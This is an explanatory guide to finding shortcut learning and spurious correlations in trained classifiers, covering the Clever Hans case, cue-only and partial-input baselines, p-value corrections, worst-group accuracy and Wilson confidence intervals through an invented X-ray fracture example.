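# How to check what a trained model has learned and record it honestly

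## What a model can learn besides its task

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples, and that rule can give right answers for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects several known cases. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A network for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, which worked because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Anyone who plans to rely on a machine-learning model therefore needs to find out which properties of an input its answers are based on, and to record the result without overstating it.

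### How training picks up cues

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one, developers collect many inputs, each with a label giving its correct class. They usually split this collection at random into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set, which they keep aside until the end.

Most image classifiers are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. For each training image the network returns a probability for every class. A loss function then turns the gap between those probabilities and the label into a single number, which is large when the right class got a low probability. The training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. In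 symbols, it looks for the weights θ that make the average loss

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where n is the number of training inputs, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the network's output and ℓ the loss for that one case. The expression contains outputs and labels and nothing else. It has no term for whether the network looked at the animal or at the snow, so any property of the input that helps to predict the label will lower the loss, and training will tend to build it in.

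A *cue* is a property of the input that a model could use, such as a printed tag, a background, a single word or the shape of a horse. An *unintended feature* is a cue that the model uses although its makers did not mean it to. A *shortcut* is an unintended feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails where the two are not linked. An unintended feature is not a shortcut if it predicts the label everywhere the model will run. Using it then does not reduce accuracy, but the makers may still object to it. For example, a lender may not want its model to infer an applicant's religion, even if religion predicts repayment well.

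When several cues predict the label, training tends to favour the one that is easiest to fit, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. A copyright tag looks much the same in every photograph, while a horse may stand, lie down, gallop or face the camera. Once the network gets most of the training images right from the tag, the loss is already low, and little remains to push the weights towards harder cues. The horses without a tag may not correct this. Delzer and Bender point out that when such exceptions are few, the network can overfit them, fitting those particular images without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

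The research literature describes this problem under several names. Delzer and Bender complain that groups working on "spurious correlations", "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" and "the Clever Hans effect" mostly cite their own members, although they all want models that rely on the right things. Geirhos and colleagues helped establish the term "shortcut learning". *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* summarises their argument that deep learning is full of decision rules that work on standard benchmarks but do not transfer when the data change. It also cites DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that models detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays can rely on text markers and on artefacts at the image border.

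### Why a high test score leaves the question open

The usual evidence that a model works is its accuracy on the test set, the share of test images it classifies correctly. This guards against memorising, because the model wasn't trained on those images. It doesn't guard against a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same link between the shortcut and the correct label in both the training and test images.

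Suppose images fall into two classes, and a cue agrees with the label in a share *p* of them. A model that used only this cue would be right on a share *p* of the training images and about the same share of the test images. In a new setting where the cue and label agree in a share *q* of cases, its accuracy would be *q*. If the cue is unrelated to the label there and the two classes are equally common, *q* is one half, which is no better than guessing. With *p* at 0.99, the original test would not reveal this problem, because a model that had learned the intended task to 99% accuracy would get the same score.

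The validation set has the same defect, so a team that keeps whichever version scores best on it may be keeping the one that depends most on the shortcut. Delzer and Bender deliberately left the link in their validation data, because people working with scarce medical images seldom have anything better. They found that the data contained too few exceptions to the link to choose between models reliably. Scores on altered images don't always reveal a shortcut either. *Mask of Truth* compared how well networks did on medical images with different parts covered up. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays, but no sign of one for photographs of the eye, in which the networks were to detect glaucoma. The researchers took the second result as a warning that this kind of comparison can miss a shortcut.

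### Linked, encoded and used

People often run together three different facts about a cue.

A cue is *linked* to the label if knowing the cue helps to predict the label. This depends only on the data. A cue is *encoded* if someone can read it from the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes between input and output. A cue is *used* if changing it changes the model's output.

A network doesn't necessarily encode a linked cue. Engineers commonly shrink images before training, which can blur a small printed tag so much that the network cannot tell tagged images from untagged ones, even though the link remains in the original files. A network can also encode a cue without using it. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs may well carry enough information to reveal whether a photograph shows a room or a garden. If it does, and swapping the backgrounds changes none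 of its predictions, then it encodes the setting without using it, at least on those images. Many networks are first trained on a large general collection of images, and these probably carry a good deal of information that they don't use for their current task.

A count of how often the tag and label occur together is evidence that the two are linked, but not evidence about any model. Reading the tag from the network's internal activity shows that the network encodes it. Showing that the network uses the tag requires changing something and observing the output. This kind of evidence varies in strength, and a later section grades it.

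### Who decides that a cue is unintended

Someone who knows the subject has to judge which cues are unintended for the task, because neither the data nor the network marks them. *RoentMod*, a paper on altering chest X-rays by computer to find shortcuts, lists three common sources of them: differences between hospitals or wards, which a model can pick up from things such as the marker for the patient's left side; patient traits, such as age, sex and size; and medical devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The judgement is sometimes easy, as with the side marker, which no radiologist would accept as a sign of disease.

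Age is a harder case, because whether it is an unintended feature depends on what the model is for. Models can estimate age accurately from an X-ray, and enlarged hearts are more common in older people, so a network trained to report enlarged hearts could lower its loss by responding to signs of age in the spine or ribs. If the task is to say whether the heart in the image is too large, those signs are irrelevant, and a model that uses them may wrongly report an enlarged heart in an old patient whose heart is normal. If the task is to estimate how likely the patient is to have heart disease, age is ordinary medical evidence and a doctor would want it included. When the outline of the heart is blurred, one doctor might let the patient's age decide a close call and another would refuse to. An engineer cannot settle the question by inspecting the network. The model's makers first have to write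 down its purpose, with a specialist's help.

### The horse that gave the effect its name

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse in Germany named Hans, who answered questions about sums, dates and spelling by tapping his hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen under the psychologist Carl Stumpf correctly concluded that no trickery was involved, since von Osten himself believed in the horse's abilities. The commission did not establish what Hans was responding to. In *Clever Hans* (1907), Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst describes how he found out.

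He first showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see, and the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For example, Hans tapped 14 times for an 8 that only the horse could see, but 8 times when the questioner also knew the number. Hans evidently could not read numbers and depended on something the questioner supplied.

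Von Osten thought Hans had extraordinary hearing and caught questions that people only spoke inwardly. But the horse answered equally well when Pfungst did not say the question even in his head. Pfungst then tested sight by fitting Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans strained so hard to see round them that the trials had to be sorted afterwards by whether he had seen the questioner. He was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly had not, and in 89% of the 56 in which he had. In the other 11, it was unclear whether he had seen the questioner. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort could not account for the failures.

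Removing a cue only partly can make it look as though the cue did not matter. This happened in an earlier test of Hans with smaller blinders. Of 108 trials, 25 were counted as ones where he could not see the questioner, and he got 24% of those right. He got 82% right in the 44 trials where he was counted as seeing the questioner, and 72% right in the 39 that were undecided. Von Osten grouped the undecided trials with the unseen ones, which made Hans appear to be right about half the time without seeing anybody. Pfungst remarks that one would have concluded from this that Hans did not need to see.

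Pfungst identified the movements by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner involuntarily bent his head and trunk a little forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. The questioner knew the answer at every public performance, so the head movement was always linked to the right answer. More performances of the same kind could not have exposed this link, however many questions Hans got right.

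### Two cases from 2026

Materials scientists use X-ray diffraction to study crystals. The regular layers of atoms scatter X-rays at particular angles and leave a pattern of bright features called Bragg reflections. Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two neural networks to estimate from such patterns how much of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, is in each of two crystal forms. They published the comparison in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, both networks trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and last on 250 experimental patterns. One of them also trained on simulated diffraction patterns in between. Both reached similarly high accuracy, but robustness tests and attention maps showed that the network trained without simulated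 patterns relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections. The simulated patterns probably caused the difference, although a single pair of networks is weak evidence that the method works in general. Noise can predict the proportions of the crystal forms only if the two are correlated in the data, for instance if similar samples were measured on the same day, and that correlation would probably not hold on a different instrument.

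The other case concerns cancer, where the misleading cue is real biology. Doctors choose some treatments by a tumour's biomarkers, which are molecular traits such as a particular mutation. Laboratories normally identify these with molecular tests, but several groups have trained networks to predict them from microscope images of the tissue, which would be faster and cheaper. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) analyses such models across several cancers, data sets and methods. CLP Magazine reports that the study used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Dawood and colleagues found that biomarkers depend strongly on one another and on other features of the disease. If one biomarker usually occurs with a second that visibly alters the tissue,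 a network trained to predict the first can lower its loss by responding to the second. As one would expect, the accuracy for a given biomarker varied substantially with the status of the others. Fayyaz Minhas, the principal investigator, compares this in the University of Warwick's announcement to judging a restaurant by the length of its queue. Such indirect evidence might be acceptable for a rough forecast of how a patient will fare, but not in a replacement for the molecular test, because the network will tend to be wrong about patients whose biomarkers do not occur in the usual combination.

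### An example to follow through the checks

The following sections apply each check to one invented classifier, which takes an X-ray and returns "fracture" or "no fracture". Many of the X-rays in its data carry the printed tag of one hospital, and the tag is correlated with the label. The classifier does well on its test set, and its makers want to know whether it relies on the bone, the tag or both. Its numbers, given in the next section, are also invented.

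The makers first list the cues the classifier could be using. They then compare its errors across parts of the test data, edit the X-rays to see whether its predictions change, and study maps of which parts of an image mattered. Next, they examine and disable parts of the network. They try the same checks on models for which they already know the right answer before they write up their findings.

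## Listing the cues a model could be using

Much of the work of finding unintended features happens before anyone examines the model. Its makers write down which features it should use and list what else in the data could predict the label. They also set some data aside so that they can later check a suspicion on examples that did not prompt it.

The statement of what the fracture classifier should use could be a single sentence listing breaks in the outline of a bone, displaced fragments, and swelling around them. A radiologist should write or approve it, because it is hard to decide whether the classifier should use some cues. A plaster cast is good evidence of a fracture, but a classifier that relies on casts won't help with a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department. The makers should decide these cases before they have results they might want to defend.

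Following an input from its origin to the finished file helps to find the other candidates. An X-ray comes from a particular hospital and machine. A technician positions the patient and adds markers, and software then crops, shrinks and compresses the picture. Any of these steps may differ between patients with and without fractures. The background is an obvious candidate in photographs, as are length and wording in text. In tables, missing values can predict the label. A doctor who is not worried about a patient may not order a blood test, so an empty field can go with a good outcome. The list should also cover how people assigned the labels. If the labels came from a field that is still in the input, the model can copy that field.

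The data held back for confirmation should come from different patients. If one patient has X-rays in both parts, the second partly repeats the first.

### The tag in the fracture example

The classifier's test set has 1,000 X-rays, 500 with a fracture and 500 without. The hospital's tag is on 450 of the X-rays with a fracture and 50 of those without. All the numbers in this example are invented.

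| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No tag | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the tag and the label are linked. Among tagged X-rays, the odds of a fracture are 450 to 50, or 9. Among untagged X-rays, they are 50 to 450, or 1/9. The odds ratio is 9 divided by 1/9, which is 81. A ratio of 1 would mean no link.

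A rule that reads only the tag, and answers "fracture" whenever there is one, is right on 450 + 450 = 900 X-rays, or 90%. The classifier is right on 937, or 93.7%. The tag gives the wrong answer on 100 X-rays, and the classifier must get at least 37 of those right to reach 937, so it must also be using something other than the tag, either the bone or another cue. Its overall accuracy would be the same whether it got exactly 37 of them right and followed the tag on every other X-ray, or got all 100 right and made its 63 errors on other X-rays.

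### Baselines that leave out most of the input

The tag rule is a *cue-only baseline*, a rule or small model whose only input is one cue. Its score shows how well a model could do using that cue alone, and is more informative when compared with the score for guessing. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the gap between a trivial predictor and a published deep-learning model a simple method can close. The tag rule closes (90 − 50)/(93.7 − 50), or 92%, of the gap. Ellington and colleagues had a language model write simple methods for 36 scientific tasks. These closed a median of 95.5% of the gap, and in 12 tasks they matched or beat the published model. The methods had the full input, so the result is not evidence of shortcuts, but it does show that a high score can easily seem impressive when nobody has tried a simple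 method.

A *partial-input baseline* is a model that gets only part of each input, for example only the border of each X-ray. Researchers can build one without naming a cue. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Researchers choose which part to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. If the model does much better than always guessing the most common class, something in that part predicts the label.

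The practice became well known through natural language inference. In this task, a model predicts whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). For SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers received a photograph's caption as the premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. A model that receives only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a network on the hypotheses alone in ten datasets. It did significantly better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and no better on the other four. On SNLI it scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for guessing. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, beating the best published result for models that had both sentences,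 which was 80.6%.

The way people wrote the hypotheses revealed the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports similar results from a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. In one of its examples, the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she does so to help provide for her family. Adding a motive is an easy way to write something that a caption neither confirms nor rules out, so phrases about motives probably came to predict "neutral". To find words that predict a label, Poliak and colleagues divided the number of times a word occurs with that label by the number of times it occurs in total.

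Questions about medical images have the same weakness. *PathoJev* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about microscope images of tissue. On the PathVQA benchmark, the larger version was right 95.1% of the time with the image and 86.2% without it, while the smaller version fell from 94.6% to 62.1%. Anyone who tested only the smaller version would badly underestimate how much the text gives away, although the larger version may also have learned more medicine. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) separates the cues in examination questions further by giving models the answer choices alone, the choices with the question, the choices with the image, or everything. A good score from the choices alone would mean that their wording gives away the answer.

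A high baseline score shows that a model *could* succeed without the rest of the input, but not that the full model does so. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by rewriting 600 examples that a baseline or a simple word-based model had got right. For the 300 examples from SNLI, they kept the hypothesis and changed the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking the ox in a green field, and in the new one she was on its back in the Sahara, so the label changed from contradiction to entailment. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would have given the old answer. On these 300 examples, the full model got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the change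 was from neutral to entailment. So it did use the premise, though not reliably for every kind of change.

A low score does not show that the data are clean either. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which each premise and each hypothesis carried a code word. Neither word was informative by itself, but the two together determined the label. A baseline with only one of the sentences could not use the code, while a model with both could score 100% without understanding either. They also found a milder case in the real data, where adding just the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. The noun "camera", for instance, helped the model reject the hypothesis that a boy is crying, because people facing a camera in these captions tend to smile.

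The strength of the baseline matters too. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) swapped premises between SNLI examples and measured how much accuracy fell. It did not fall at all for a simple word-based model, which suggested that the premises were irrelevant, but it fell by 26 to 37 percentage points for four stronger networks. Shao also built a question-answering dataset in which a baseline using only background information about each question reached 64% of the full system's accuracy. Swapping the evidence passages had no effect on the full system, although the 64% figure alone looks moderately reassuring.

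### Testing many candidates

A real list may hold dozens of cues, and some will line up with the label by accident. *Fisher's exact test* gives the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed. Suppose there were only 20 X-rays, 10 with a fracture, and that 10 carried a tag, 9 of them with a fracture. The odds ratio would again be 81. There are 184,756 ways to place 10 tags on 20 X-rays. In 101 of them at least nine tags land on fractures, and another 101 are just as lopsided in the other direction, so the p-value is 202/184,756, or about 0.001. With the full 1,000 X-rays the odds ratio is the same, but the p-value is so small that chance is not a plausible explanation. In a very large dataset even a trivial link can have a tiny p-value, so the list should give the odds ratio as well.

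By convention, researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. A cue with no link to the label then has up to a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. With 20 independent tests and nothing to find, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) explains two common ways to limit false alarms when testing many cues. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a cue is flagged only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it can miss real links. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the cues it flags. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at or below 0.05 × *k*/*m*,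 and flags the cues with the *k* smallest p-values.

Jafari and Ansari-Pour work through an example with ten p-values, four of which are below 0.05: 0.0001, 0.001, 0.006 and 0.03. Bonferroni sets the threshold at 0.005 and keeps the first two. Benjamini–Hochberg sets thresholds of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020 for the four and keeps the first three. This more lenient procedure suits a list of possible cues, because a false alarm only leads to an extra check later, while a missed cue may never come up again.

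In text, any word could be a cue. *Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that in a proper language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, and tests the words of SNLI against that assumption with a Bonferroni correction. *CKBP v2* (2023) applies the same test to a collection of statements that people had judged plausible or implausible. With 3,852 words and an overall threshold of 0.01, a word was flagged only if its p-value was below about 0.0000026. The test flagged 83 words, none common enough to affect the scores much.

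These corrections work only if the makers count every test they run. If they try four ways of grouping X-ray machines and report the one that gave a link, they have run four tests. A simpler safeguard is to repeat the test on the data they set aside. They carry over only the cues that passed the first time, define them exactly as before, and correct for that smaller number. The link will usually be somewhat weaker the second time, because the strongest of many candidates tends to look strong partly by chance. If the tag's link passes again, it is a real property of this collection. Only data from other hospitals can show whether it holds there too.

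### Two dataset audits

Software can do part of this ranking. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT for medical datasets (ICT&health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, July 2026). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool gives every recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and *detectability* measures how well a separate model can infer the attribute from the input. A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute is both informative about the label and detectable in the input.

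Utility is based on mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. In the fracture example, H(Y) is 1 bit because the two classes are equally common. Knowing whether an X-ray has the tag reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Detectability is harder to measure fairly. Suppose the makers want to know whether the tag is still legible after they shrink the images, so they train a network to predict the tag from them. A network that recognised every fracture could guess the tag correctly 90% of the time, even if no trace of the tag remained in the image. In such cases G-AUDIT trains separate models within each class, where recognising the condition no longer helps.

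Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign. The year of collection and the original height and width of the image ranked highest, with utility of about 0.05 and detectability of nearly 0.9. They had shrunk or cropped every image to the same size, so the original size must have left other traces, perhaps of the camera or the clinic. Patient age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark with the same utility as the real attributes, trained a model, and reversed the link between the mark and the label at test time. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, dropped by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and the reversal was complete. In a second dataset, of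 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

The other audit covers classifiers that network operators use to tell which application or malicious program produced a stream of encrypted internet traffic. The content is unreadable, so the classifiers depend largely on packet headers, which hold addresses, timestamps and technical settings. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) extracted the header fields from 19 public datasets and ranked them by a version of mutual information that corrects for chance. In their method, an expert then sorts the top fields into three groups: identifiers that leak the label, such as addresses; absolute values that mark a particular session, such as raw timestamps; and settings that depend on the network, such as the amount of data a computer is ready to receive. The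 distribution of that amount changed greatly between a fast network and a slow, unreliable one running the same applications, while packet lengths hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues tested the suspected cues by overwriting fields and measuring accuracy again on six of the datasets. Overwriting the addresses and port numbers lowered accuracy on all six. For one set of private-network (VPN) traffic, replacing them with random values cut a neural network's accuracy from 88.5% to 78.2%. Server names also ranked high, but randomising them in the same data raised accuracy slightly, to 89.8%. A high rank is therefore only a reason to test a cue. A low rank doesn't rule a cue out either. The code words of Feng and colleagues individually share no information with the label and would rank at the bottom, contrary to Wang and colleagues' argument that any field a model exploits must share information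 with the label and should therefore appear near the top.

A specialist still has to judge which of the flagged cues are unintended. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) explains why for text quality. The same association between a feature and a label can arise because the feature makes a text better or because of how someone collected the texts, and no statistic computed from the texts, features and labels can distinguish these two causes.

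### Writing down predictions

For each remaining cue, the makers write down what they expect to observe if the model uses it and if it does not. For the tag, they might predict that erasing it will change the classifier's answer more often than erasing a blank patch of the same size. If the classifier ignores the tag, the two edits should change its answer about equally often. The makers should also state how large a difference would count, which X-rays they will use, and what result would make them stop suspecting the cue. They then date the page and leave it unchanged.

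Without such a page, almost any result can seem to confirm a suspicion. If erasing the tag changes few answers, someone who believes the model uses the shortcut can argue that the erasure was incomplete, while a skeptic can consider the matter settled. Incomplete erasure may be a fair objection, as Pfungst's trouble with the horse's blinders showed, but it carries more weight if the makers have said beforehand how they will check that the tag is gone. The page should also keep the suspected cues that tests didn't support, so readers know how many there were.

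### Cues that nobody thought of

The main weakness of this approach is that the list contains only cues that someone thought of or happened to record. G-AUDIT cannot rank the X-ray machine as a cue if no one entered it in the database. Feng and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every way a model might cheat. Some cues are also invisible, so a person could look through thousands of images without noticing them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports that image models pick up traces of JPEG compression, sharpening, focal length and camera model when these are correlated with the content of the training pictures.

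Asking the people who collected the data can fill some gaps in the list, because they often know of oddities that no database records. A partial-input baseline can also help, because it does not depend on the list. If the makers cover the bone in every X-ray and a new model trained on those images still beats guessing, something outside the bone predicts the label, and the makers can search for it. This would have revealed the tag even if nobody had noticed it, but it would miss a cue on the bone itself, such as a metal screw from an earlier operation.

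## Comparing errors across subgroups

The first test of the model itself uses only its answers on the test set. For each suspected cue, the makers divide the test set into *subgroups*, parts of the data defined by a shared property, with one subgroup for each combination of cue and label. They count the inputs in each subgroup and compute the model's accuracy on them. They look first at the subgroups where the cue points to the wrong label, because a model that relies on the cue will do badly there.

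The fracture example has four such subgroups. The numbers, as before, are invented.

| Subgroup | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture, tag | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Fracture, no tag | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| No fracture, tag | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| No fracture, no tag | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 937 | 93.7% |

The classifier makes 63 errors, 45 of them on the 100 X-rays where the tag and label disagree. It gets the other 55 of those X-rays right, which is not much better than guessing, while the tag rule from the previous section gets all 100 wrong.

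Splitting the data by tag alone would have hidden the problem. The classifier is right on 468 of the 500 tagged X-rays (93.6%) and 469 of the 500 untagged ones (93.8%). In each group, the presence or absence of the tag points to the right answer for 450 X-rays and the wrong one for 50, so the averages are almost equal. Splitting by label alone gives the same two percentages.

The overall accuracy of 93.7% depends on this mixture of subgroups. Suppose another hospital prints the tag on half its X-rays, whether or not they show a fracture, so that the four subgroups are equally common. If the accuracy within each subgroup stays the same, the overall accuracy falls to (98 + 56 + 54 + 98)/4 = 76.5%. At a hospital that never prints the tag, the classifier would miss 44% of fractures.

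### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers often condense such a table into its lowest entry, the *worst-group accuracy*. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) defines a group as a pair g = (a, y), where a is the value of the cue and y is the label. The worst-group accuracy is then

min over g of (correct answers in g) / (inputs in g),

which is 54% for the fracture classifier. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) illustrates how much an average can hide. It includes Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which landbirds usually appear against land and waterbirds against water. Two training methods, DFR and JTT, both reached an average accuracy of 93.3%, but their worst-group accuracies were 92.9% and 86.7%.

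A low worst-group accuracy could also mean that the model does badly everywhere. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore reports it beside *cue-aligned accuracy*, the accuracy on inputs whose cue agrees with the label. The fracture classifier's cue-aligned accuracy is 98%. Comparing both measures before and after an attempted repair also shows whether the weak subgroups improved at the expense of the others.

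With many small groups, the lowest score tends to be low partly by chance. If a model had a true accuracy of 80% in each of twenty groups of 50 inputs, the worst group would typically score about 70%.

Whether subgroups appear to differ can also depend on the measure. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present a toolbox for comparing subgroups in medical imaging and try it on a skin lesion classifier. The classifier's accuracy differed significantly between patient groups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others. Its AUC, which does not depend on how common the condition is, did not differ significantly. Forming subgroups by both cue and label avoids this problem, because every input in a subgroup then has the same label.

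However, AUC can miss a shortcut. If a tag raises the classifier's score by the same amount on every tagged X-ray, the ranking of those X-rays stays the same, and so does their AUC. But more healthy patients will cross the threshold for "fracture". Sutariya and Petersen found a broadly similar gap in a chest X-ray model. The model correctly avoided labelling sick patients "no finding" at different rates across racial groups, although AUC did not differ significantly.

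### Confidence intervals

Fifty X-rays is a small sample, and a different fifty untagged fractures would probably have given a count other than 28. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed accuracy and n is the number of cases. It works poorly for small samples and for accuracies near 100%; for a subgroup with 10 of 10 correct, it runs from 100% to 100%.

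The *Wilson interval* starts from the possible true accuracies instead. If the true accuracy is p, the number of correct answers X varies around np with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives the interval as the set of all values of p for which the observed count is not too far from np:

|X − np| / √(np(1 − p)) ≤ z,

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

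[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For 28 of 50, the range is (0.598 ± 0.143)/1.077, or about 42% to 69%. For 27 of 50 it is about 40% to 67%, and for 441 of 450 about 96% to 99%. The ranges for the weak subgroups lie far below those for the strong ones, so chance is not a plausible explanation of the gap. The ranges for the two weak subgroups overlap almost completely, so these data are not evidence that false alarms are a bigger problem than missed fractures.

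For a score of 10 out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the interval is not centred on the observed proportion, which helps keep it from shrinking to zero width or extending past 100%. In simulations for *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the textbook 95% interval contained the true value less than 95% of the time, especially in small samples with high accuracy. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and its lowest was 89%, with 11 cases and a true accuracy of 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes the Wilson interval the default for right-or-wrong outcomes, and Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox also uses it.

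These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, examined speech recognition on 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they treated every clip as independent, they found strong evidence that the effects of race and gender on errors did not simply add up. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, the intervals became much wider and that evidence disappeared. If some patients have several X-rays in the test set, the makers of the fracture classifier should likewise treat each patient, rather than each X-ray, as one case.

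### Very small subgroups

Combining several properties quickly shrinks the subgroups. Herlihy and colleagues used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 and 6 were both Hispanic and over 80. Eight of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than ten patients.

Results from small subgroups can mislead. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compares how well two models predict deaths in intensive care across 158 subgroups. Three quarters of the subgroups defined by one property were large enough for a reliable comparison, but none of those defined by three properties were. The paper's method also reported a difference in 60.6% of simulated groups of 25 patients on whom the two models did equally well.

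The best way to narrow a subgroup's interval is to collect more cases from that subgroup. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the interval for untagged fractures would take about 200 of them in total. They make up 5% of the test data, so finding another 150 by random collection would take about 3,000 more X-rays. Asking hospitals specifically for untagged fractures would take less work. The makers should select these X-rays by tag and label only. If they looked for ones that the classifier gets wrong, the measured accuracy would be too low.

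Pooling subgroups is another option, but it can hide the effect being studied. Merging the two subgroups in which the tag is misleading is reasonable, because a classifier that relies on the tag should do badly on both. Together they give 55 of 100 correct, with an interval of about 45% to 64%. Merging all untagged X-rays gives 93.8% correct, which hides the missed fractures.

Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox skips subgroups below a minimum size that the user sets. It tests each of the others against a complementary group that differs in every defining property, and corrects for the number of tests. For women under 25, the complement is men aged 25 or over. This needs far fewer tests than comparing every pair, but it works poorly when subgroups combine a cue with a label. The complement of untagged fractures would be tagged X-rays without a fracture, and comparing 56% with 54% would not reveal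 a shortcut. For a suspected shortcut, the makers should compare subgroups with the same label, such as fractures with and without the tag.

Regression can borrow information from related subgroups without merging them. Herlihy and colleagues start with the measured accuracy (or another score) Z_a of each subgroup a, and fit a formula θ₀ + θ·φ_a to these scores. Here φ_a lists the subgroup's properties, such as its age band and average medical history, and includes a separate indicator for that exact subgroup. They choose the coefficients θ₀ and θ that minimise

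Σ_a (1/σ_a²)(θ₀ + θ·φ_a − Z_a)² + λ‖θ‖₁.

The first term keeps the estimates close to the measured scores, but less strictly for small subgroups, whose variance σ_a² is large. The second term penalises the total size of the coefficients in θ. The formula returns the measured scores if λ is zero, and gives every subgroup the same estimate if λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose the value in between that best predicts data left out of the fit. On the diabetes data, the method was considerably more accurate than measuring each subgroup separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as intended.

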